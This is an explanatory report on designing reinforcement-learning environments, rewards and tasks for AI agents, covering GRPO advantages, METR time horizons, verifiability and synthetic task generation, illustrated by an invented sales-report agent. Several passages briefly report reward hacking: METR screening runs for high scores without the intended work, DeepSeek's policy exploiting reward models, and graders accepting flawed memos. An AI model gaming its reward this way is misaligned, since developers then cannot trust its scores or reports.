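# Choosing reinforcement-learning environments and rewards for AI agents

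## How an AI agent learns from an environment and a reward

An AI agent is a language model that does a job in several steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Reinforcement learning is one way to improve it. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The environment is the software in which the attempts take place, including the data, the tools and the effects of each action. People have to choose the environment and the reward, because the learning algorithm supplies neither. The model tends to get better at whatever earns the reward, whether or not that is what people intended.

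### The parts of an environment

The running example is an invented agent that compiles a company's monthly sales report. The figures are in emails from the regional offices, a database of orders and a spreadsheet. The agent has to reconcile them, fill in the new month and write a covering memo for management.

To train a model on this job, a developer builds a simulated office where mistakes do no real harm. The starting state is everything in that office before the first action: the inbox, including one email that corrects a figure in another, the order tables and the half-filled spreadsheet. The instruction is the request the agent receives, such as "Prepare the October sales report and a one-page memo." The tools are the actions the agent can take, such as searching the inbox, running a database query, writing to a cell and saving a document. Some of these actions change the state. A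 query doesn't change the database, but overwriting September's column destroys figures the agent may need ten steps later, and the environment must keep that change in place. The grader, which many papers call a "verifier", checks the work and may be a program, another model or a person. For the spreadsheet, it could be a short program that compares the agent's totals with correct totals hidden from the agent.

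Newcomers can easily overlook the scaffold, the program that surrounds the model. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical overview, lists it among the five parts of every agent environment, along with the task specification, the store of state, the tools and the verifier. A language model only produces text, so something else has to turn the text into actions. *Agentic RL*, a guide to current training methods, describes a loop in which the model writes a tool call in an agreed format and generation pauses while the scaffold runs the call. The scaffold adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model declares the job finished, a test passes or the number of steps reaches a limit.

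Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They found that some people use "environment" to mean a single container with one task, while others mean a collection with many tasks. In this report, a task is a starting state, an instruction and a grader, set inside an environment. The simulated office is therefore one environment, and it can hold hundreds of tasks. For example, one task might cover another month, another might have a missing regional email, and a third might have duplicate orders in the database.

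### The same thing in one line

Researchers usually write this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step with incomplete information. In the compact form of *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), it reads:

aₜ ~ π(· | g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ),  r = R(τ)

Here g is the instruction. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The policy π is the model, seen as a rule that turns everything observed and done so far into probabilities for the next action. P is the environment's rule for what happens next. The rollout τ is the whole record of the attempt, and R assigns it a reward r. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

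The environment is partially observable because the correcting email is part of the state from the start but appears in no observation until the agent opens it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the policy has to depend on the history and not just on the latest screen. What counts as one action is a matter of convention. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats the model's entire output in one call as an action, while other formulations treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action.

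The formula above has one reward for the complete rollout, called an outcome reward. A developer can also use process rewards, which score single steps or stages, such as each region's figures as they come in.

### One training step

A training step begins with several copies of the same task. The training program might set up eight identical offices and run the same policy in each. The copies have to be separate because if two rollouts shared a spreadsheet, one could overwrite the other's totals. The rollouts still differ because the model samples each token from a probability distribution. The agent might open the correcting email in one rollout, and query the wrong month and record the result in another.

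Next, the grader scores all eight rollouts. In this example, which ignores the memo for now, a rollout earns 1 if every total is correct and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight succeed. The training program must turn these scores into a direction for the update. Raw scores are a poor guide because a success means more on a task where most attempts fail than on one where nearly all pass. The program needs the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected for this policy on this task.

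An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the expectation from a second model, which has to learn alongside the policy and is typically of similar size. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used the other attempts at the same question as the yardstick. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), defines the advantage of rollout i in a group of n as

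Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two successes in eight the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure one of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Across the group the advantages add up to zero. Other splits of the same eight rollouts give:

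| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success in a group of eight attempts and discourages a lone failure just as strongly. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

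The figures above use the population standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do. The other common convention divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root, which would give a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things on which the estimate depends, along with group size and the spread of rewards. Programs also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical. Dividing by the standard deviation is itself a choice, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because their standard deviation is small.

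The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A pointless database query in a successful rollout is therefore reinforced as much as the decision to open the correcting email, and training can separate the two only by averaging over many rollouts. Rollouts also contain text returned by tools, which the model did not write. *Agentic RL* reviews one method, ToRL, that trains models to reason with a code interpreter and leaves the interpreter's output out of the calculation.

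GRPO discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, and once the ratio passes a set limit in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. A penalty term also discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. The updated policy then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. To train the model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, a total of more than five million answers.

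GRPO is the most common choice for agents, but GLM-5.2's developers went back to PPO for long tasks, where rollouts varied so much in length that comparing them within a group was awkward. Choosing an environment and reward is much the same problem under either method.

### How this differs from learning from examples

The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in examples of the job done well, written by people or by a stronger model. *DeepSeekMath* describes both approaches with a single formula. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of text and gives all of it a weight of 1, whereas GRPO uses text that the current policy has just produced and weights it by the advantage, which can be negative.

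DeepSeek tested both differences on a small model with 1.3 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. In one comparison, the model trained only on correct answers, drawn either from its starting version or from its current one. Both approaches did about equally well early on, but answers from the current version later gave clearly better results, as one would expect once the model had changed. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better still. These results come from short mathematical answers, but the reasoning also applies to agents and is probably stronger there. An agent trained on flawless sales reports will sooner or later make a mistake, such as querying the wrong month, that the examples never showed it how to handle. Rollouts include the model's own mistakes and their consequences, and some include recoveries that the reward can reinforce.

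Training on examples may also limit how well a model can reason. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human reasoning keeps a model from surpassing the people it copies, so DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any supervised stage. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of worked examples.

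Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy already does occasionally. If no rollout ever produces a correct sales report, there is nothing to reinforce. In *DeepSeekMath*, training made the model's most frequent answer correct more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. DeepSeek thought training had made correct answers more probable without adding much basic ability, and suspected that this was partly because it had used familiar questions and simple sampling.

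So most developers combine the methods. They begin with supervised training on successful rollouts, called a warm start, and move to reinforcement learning once the model succeeds some of the time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said to use supervised training alone when good rollouts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get.

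### From preferences to agents

Reinforcement learning first became a standard part of language-model training as a way to make models helpful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the output a person would prefer. That prediction served as the reward in a last stage of training with PPO. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This training involved hardly any environment. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formally define preference training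 as a decision process with a single step, which ends after the model gives one response to one prompt.

In training for mathematics and programming, the reward shifted toward simple rules that check the model's output. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME papers with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and that its performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published a detailed training recipe in January 2025. For reasoning problems, its reward came from rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether code passed its test cases, and whether the output kept to the required format. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems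 because it had found that the policy learned to exploit them in long training runs.

Zhang and colleagues place the turn to agents after this, with models such as OpenAI's o3 that combine long reasoning with tools. By the end of 2025, developers' training tasks reflected the shift. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 tasks for a coding agent, 50,275 for a search agent, 5,908 that required a code interpreter and 4,417 general tasks. The general tasks ran in 1,827 environments that another agent had built. The sales report is an example of office work, which Barber and Denain's interviewees expected to be among the next areas of growth. Such work also includes expense reports, customer records and spreadsheets.

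This move made tasks scarce. A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, and there are plenty of both in print. An agent task needs a working environment, such as an office, web shop or code repository, set up so that the job is possible but not trivial. It also needs a grader that recognises any valid solution. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, existing benchmarks typically hold a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. More computing power does not help if the tasks are poor, because the model uses it on attempts that teach it nothing or teach it the wrong thing.

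It is harder to say how much now depends on tasks. DeepSeek makes the strongest claim, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company used established training algorithms and put nearly all its effort after pre-training into synthesizing tasks and environments. It credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to their scale, diversity and verifiability, and concludes that work on data and environments currently yields much more than work on new algorithms. The first claim is believable, though a team that doesn't change its algorithm will naturally find that its gains came from elsewhere. Supporting the second would require a comparison in which the algorithm received the same effort, and GLM-5.2's return to PPO suggests that the algorithm still matters, at least on long tasks.

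## Placing a task by complexity, time horizon and verifiability

Three properties help a developer decide whether a task is worth building. Task complexity is how much the task demands at each point, in tools, dependencies between steps, hidden information and possible choices. The time horizon is how long the task takes a skilled person. Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a grader can score the result. A single measure of difficulty would hide the differences between these properties. For example, the covering memo in the sales report needs hardly any tools and takes a person less than an hour, but it is the hardest part of the job to score. Pass rate is separate from all three because it describes a particular policy and changes as that policy learns.

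### Complexity

Complexity has no standard unit, so in practice developers count features of a task, such as tool calls and sub-goals. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to build training environments, describes how tasks have grown more complex. Early tasks needed a single tool call. Later ones needed many turns, then nested sub-goals, and then branching plans in which each step depends on the result of the last one. The survey calls the length of a sequence of tool calls "depth" and the number of sub-goals under one objective "width".

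Suppose the company in the running example has five regional offices. The agent needs only four tools, but the number of tools is a poor measure of complexity by itself, since one general tool, such as a command line, can replace fifty narrow ones.

The dependencies between steps are more informative. The developer can draw each step as a box, with an arrow wherever one step needs another's result. Reading the five regional emails gives five boxes with no arrows between them, so the width is five. The longest chain also has five boxes: find the correcting email, change that region's figure, compare it with the database, enter the total, and explain the change in the memo. A mistake at the start of this chain spoils every later step, whereas misreading one office's email leaves the other four figures intact.

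A developer can also count the hidden facts, such as the correcting email or a set of duplicate orders, and the actions needed to uncover each one. Hidden facts are harder to find when nothing prompts the agent to look for them. For example, an empty cell for a missing region is easier to notice than a wrong figure that looks normal.

The last count is the number of composed subtasks, which are parts that could each be a task on their own. The sales report has at least four: extracting figures from emails, reconciling them with the orders, filling in the spreadsheet and writing the memo. These require different skills, so an agent that has mastered one may still fail at another.

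All these counts depend on the developer's choices. If the office had a tool that returned reconciled totals, the longest chain would shrink from five steps to three. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, distinguish an environment from the tasks set inside it, and a developer can make either more complex. New tools and new kinds of record change the environment, while one more correcting email changes only the starting state. In their survey, Huang and colleagues repeat an argument that simple tasks in complex environments may train agents better than complex tasks in simple ones. If that holds, a developer should add tools and kinds of record to the office before writing elaborate instructions.

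### Episode length and human time

An agent's task can be long in two senses. Episode length is the number of actions or tokens in a rollout, and the time horizon is how long the task takes a skilled person. Entering 200 figures takes 200 actions if the agent's tool writes one cell at a time, but only one if the tool accepts a whole column. The time a person would need is the same in both cases. Confusingly, papers on reinforcement learning use "horizon" for the point at which an episode ends, as Luo and colleagues do. Longer episodes raise computing costs and make learning harder, but human time is a better guide to how much work a task contains.

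The usual measure based on human time is a model's 50% time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

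METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For two people who took 2 hours and 4.5 hours, that is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours, slightly less than the ordinary average, because the geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work.

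The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time for a task and p is the agent's probability of success. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is the amount by which its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to one half gives log₂ t = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

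Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope β of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, start with the log-odds of 80%, which are log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.386. The agent gains 0.6 each time the task is halved, so it needs 1.386/0.6 ≈ 2.31 halvings. Four hours is 240 minutes, and 240/2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes. The same curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
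| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope per factor of e (about 2.72) instead of per doubling. A slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.6/0.693 ≈ 0.87, and the formula again gives 48 minutes.

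These numbers are close to those of a real model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.56 per doubling. So a company that wants a reliable assistant should expect it to manage much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests. On the invented curve above, the 99% horizon is only about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

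An agent's pass rate can also vary widely between tasks whose length is near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer therefore can't infer the pass rate of a particular task from how long it takes people.

METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Of the earlier counts, adding width lengthens only the episode, while adding depth can lengthen both the episode and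 the horizon. If the company opened forty more offices, the sales report would become a bigger job but hardly a longer one in METR's sense, unless an error in one office's figures changed how the agent had to read the next office's.

### The limits of the time measurements

METR has warned on its website since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. They are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people an estimated 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the point where a model's success rate falls to 50% to locate that point. Once a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called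 the suite nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, METR published the first results from a newer task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take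 a person about a working week. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite and does not indicate what current models can do.

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty even on shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid human timings for them.

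The human timings can also be biased. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the timings affects the results. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and taking account of them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an experienced employee, because the people it hires come to each task without context.

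This level of accuracy is usually enough for choosing training tasks. A developer can ask two or three people to do the sales report, note how much they already knew, and place the task in a broad band such as minutes, hours, days or weeks. The difference between a three-hour and a four-hour task is too small to matter.

### Verifiability

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Wei gives five properties that make a task easy to verify:

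- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A grader can check a solution within seconds.
- A grader can check many solutions at the same time.
- The score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The score can rank many solutions to the same problem, and doesn't just separate right from wrong.

The spreadsheet in the sales report does well on this list. Accountants would agree on the totals, and a program can compare thousands of copies with the correct figures in seconds and rank them by how many regional totals are right. The memo does badly because two managers may disagree about which trend deserved the first paragraph, and each needs several minutes to read it.

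A developer can measure these properties by having two experts independently score a sample of rollouts. The share of rollouts on which the experts agree shows how objective the task is. Comparing the grader's scores with the experts' gives the rates at which the grader accepts bad work and rejects good work. The developer can also record the time and cost of each check.

Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. Without such help, some tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as his examples of adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing code. Reconciling the sales figures is similar, since a checker with no answer key would have to redo the reconciliation. But a developer who builds the office can choose the correct totals first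 and then generate emails and orders consistent with them, which provides an answer key with almost no extra work.

*Verifiability*, a short essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives three conditions for an AI model to practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Nearly all of Wei's properties concern the grader, whereas two of Karpathy's three conditions concern the environment. The difference matters when the agent deals with the real world, where a task can be easy to grade but impossible to reset. Suppose the agent emails real customers, and the reward is the number who reply within an hour. The count is objective and easy to obtain, but nobody can make the customers forget the first message before the second attempt. A simulated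 office can be reset, which is a large part of the reason for building one.

### The verifier's law and its critics

Wei uses these properties to derive what he calls the verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He later calls it a rule in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, which is a better name. He says ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but nobody has a scale for measuring either. The rule also sets no deadline, so a verifiable problem that AI hasn't solved can't refute it.

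Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If nearly all well-known benchmarks are easy to verify, they can't show how AI would have done on benchmarks that are hard to verify. METR's newer suite allows a rough comparison. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the rule, but these tasks also differ from coding in other ways, and it would take many more such cases to support the rule.

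Mathematics provides stronger support. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of new results, and computer programs checked them. Formal proof has Wei's first four properties almost perfectly, because the program checks every step mechanically. It lacks the fifth, because a proof with one gap fails just as a page of nonsense does. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from an open problem if every attempt fails, so its ability has to come from elsewhere, including training on other problems it could sometimes solve. The proofs therefore support the rule for whole fields where checking is easy, but not the narrower claim that a model can learn any single checkable task by practising it.

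Google's AlphaEvolve, Wei's main example, instead repeatedly proposed and tested solutions to one problem at a time, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Each attempt is scored by the size of the outer hexagon, so a slightly better packing gets a slightly better score, and the search can improve step by step before it finds the best answer.

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the given formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended question. Similarly, a program can confirm that the totals in the sales report match the answer key, but not that management wanted October's orders counted by delivery date.

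Critics object to the starting assumption that checking is easier than doing, which is often false. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Wei himself notes that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years.

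The usual reply is that a grader can require evidence and reject any answer it can't follow, so it doesn't have to judge every conceivable answer. For example, someone who asks for a program that stops can insist on one that obviously does. This works well for proofs, which are designed to serve as evidence. A developer can do something similar for the memo by requiring the agent to cite the spreadsheet cell behind every figure. The drawback is that the grader will reject some good work because it is hard to check, and the agent will learn to avoid such work.

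The reply is weaker for claims that something is absent. If an expert points to a security hole in code, others can usually confirm it, but confirming that the code has no holes means ruling out every possible one. "This memo contains nothing misleading" is the same kind of claim. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any output the grader accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. A grader that performs well on ordinary memos may do much worse on memos from an agent that has had thousands of attempts to get its memos accepted. Developers should therefore measure verifiability again as the policy changes, using its current outputs.

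The objection means that being easy to check by eye is a poor test of whether a task is suitable for training. It doesn't overturn Wei's rule, which is about tasks that are easy to verify, and Wei accepts that many are not.

### Two published maps

The two surveys cited above also offer complete classifications, and their differences are useful to someone choosing tasks. Huang and colleagues follow the order of the training loop, in which the environment generates tasks, the agent carries them out, and the environment returns feedback. The generation stage covers how complex and diverse the tasks are and how they are adjusted to the agent's current ability. The execution stage covers how freely the agent can interact and how realistic its observations are. The feedback stage covers how frequent, detailed, automatic, objective and robust the feedback is.

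Luo and colleagues began with 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 environments to analyze closely. They sort these by seven features: the number of agents, the field of application, the abilities required, how much of the state the agent can see, the mix of text, images and other inputs, the kinds of action available, and the form of the reward. Their survey covers a much wider range of environments, including robots and board games.

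For a developer of office agents, the map by Luo and colleagues describes complexity better than the one by Huang and colleagues, because it treats hidden information and the kinds of action as separate features. It is weaker on verifiability, because it records how often a reward arrives and where it comes from but has no separate heading for whether the reward is right. Huang and colleagues cover this under objectivity and robustness. Neither map includes how long a task takes a human, which is a serious gap for choosing agent tasks, because two tasks can have the same tools, hidden information and kind of reward and still differ by a week of human work.

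### Eight tasks placed

The table combines parts of the sales report with examples from Wei and METR. The human times are rough estimates.

| Task | Complexity | Human time | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one region's October total | Low: one tool, one step | 2 minutes | High: one number to compare |
| Reconcile the emails, database and spreadsheet | Moderate: three tools, a chain of steps, a hidden correction | 2 hours | High with an answer key, otherwise about as costly as doing the task |
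| Write the covering memo from finished figures | Low in tools, with many possible choices | 45 minutes | Mixed: figures are easy to check, emphasis is not |
| Solve 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems | Low: great width, no dependencies between problems | 1 hour, done 1,000 times | High with an answer key |
| Debug a complex system | High: each fix reveals new problems | Several hours or days | High if the tests cover the faults |
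| Write a formal proof of an open problem | Few tools, very deep dependencies | Months or years | Very high once the formal statement is right |
| Propose a healthier diet | Low | Minutes | Very low: years of study |
| Design an AI evaluation that researchers find useful | High: open-ended, with many possible choices | Days or weeks | Low: experts have to judge it |

More complex tasks often take people longer. Reconciling the figures uses more tools and a longer chain of steps than looking up one total, and it takes a person sixty times as long. Larger tasks also tend to be harder to verify, because the grader has more to check and more valid solutions to recognise. Debugging is likewise harder to verify in a bigger system, which needs more tests.

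The exceptions matter more when choosing tasks. A formal proof can take mathematicians years to write but a computer very little time to check. The diet is quick to produce but slow to check. The thousand mathematics problems are short tasks combined into a very long episode, so training on them would use a lot of compute without teaching an agent to keep track of a long job. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite covers only part of the table, because METR chose tasks that a program can score. A model's horizon on that suite is therefore weak evidence of how well it would write the memo or design evaluations, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and under more holistic scoring.

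The sales report doesn't fit into one row because its spreadsheet and memo differ, most of all in verifiability. They need different graders even though one agent produces both in a single rollout. If the developer scores only the spreadsheet's totals, the agent isn't rewarded for writing a better memo.

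## Building environments and tasks in quantity

Training an agent takes thousands of tasks, and having experts write them is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly generate them with language models and ordinary programs. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* compares ten published systems and finds that they all follow much the same steps. The developer finds a source, builds a working environment from it, derives tasks, has a strong model attempt them, and discards any that prove broken or useless.

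### Sources and working worlds

How realistic the tasks can be depends largely on the source material. Code repositories are the richest source, because they contain real programs along with tests. Tool documentation describes each tool's inputs and outputs but contains no data for the tools to work on, though the web has plenty. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, took its topics from tool documentation and from product plans for particular industries, then used a research agent to fill a database for each topic from the web. A developer can also start with almost no source material. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 scenarios, such as online shops and travel services.

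*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) points out that the most valuable software, such as email, banking and health records, sits behind a login, where every attempt would change a real account. Because a real service can't be reset between attempts, the developer builds a copy, usually around a database. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats every tool call as either reading from a database or writing to it, so restoring a saved copy of the database resets the whole environment.

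Environments have become cheap to build. Agent World Model generated them for about $57 per 100 in model fees. For each scenario, a language model writes ten tasks, then the database tables those tasks need, sample records, the code for the tools, and code that compares the database before and after a rollout. A program runs each piece and returns any error message to the model, which gets up to five tries. More than 85% of the pieces worked the first time. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

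Environment code can run and still contain bugs. When two language models reviewed 100 of these environments, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. The team's inspection traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, but the reviewers classified 14% and 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of bugs. An impossible task is worse than a missing one because the agent scores zero even when its work is competent.

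A language model can also simulate an environment by generating each tool's response. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with coded environments, using the same tasks and tools for both and GPT-5 as the simulator. On BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8 before training, 52.5 after training in the simulated environments and 65.9 after training in the coded ones. On MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers, the corresponding scores were 6.7%, 6.2% and 11.2%. A better simulator might narrow the gap, but it would still need a model call for every step, and its responses could still contradict the agent's earlier changes, such as overwriting September's column.

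### Four ways to derive tasks

A developer can make a repair task by breaking a working system. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this with 128 Python repositories. An agent installed each repository, and a person spent about seven minutes checking each installation. Programs and language models then introduced bugs, and the team kept a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. Those tests became the grader, and a language model wrote a bug report as the instruction. The team produced 50,137 tasks with $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work.

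The bug-making methods differed in yield and in the quality of the training data. For each method, the team trained a small model on about 500 successful rollouts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| How the bug arises | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
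| A program alters the code, for example by removing a condition | 40.2% | almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A model undoes a past improvement to the code | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

Asking for a bug outright had the highest yield of usable tasks but produced the worst training data, so yield is a poor guide to choosing a method. The other three methods scored too close together to rank, and a cheap program did about as well as a language model.

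The wording of the instruction mattered too, because an instruction that reveals how the work will be graded lets the agent skip steps it should learn. When the bug report included the code of a failing test, the trained model tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of the 500 test issues, compared with 379 with an ordinary report written by a language model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how good artificial bugs are. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which SWE-smith did slightly worse than SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues, and concludes that real data is inherently more effective. Yang and colleagues had found SWE-smith about 8 points ahead with equal amounts of data, but the agents they compared ran in different scaffolds. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so neither result settles which set is better for reinforcement learning.

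A developer who has no working system to break can start from the tools. Fang and colleagues collected more than 30,000 tools and built a graph that links two tools when their parameters are similar enough. A clustering program divided the graph into more than 1,000 domains, and a language model checked the links within each one. To make a task, a program starts at a random tool and follows the links, running each call on the database. In the sales office, the program might search the inbox, open an email, query that region's orders and write a total to the spreadsheet. The calls are then turned into a request that a user might make. Because the program has already run the calls, the correct final state of the database is known.

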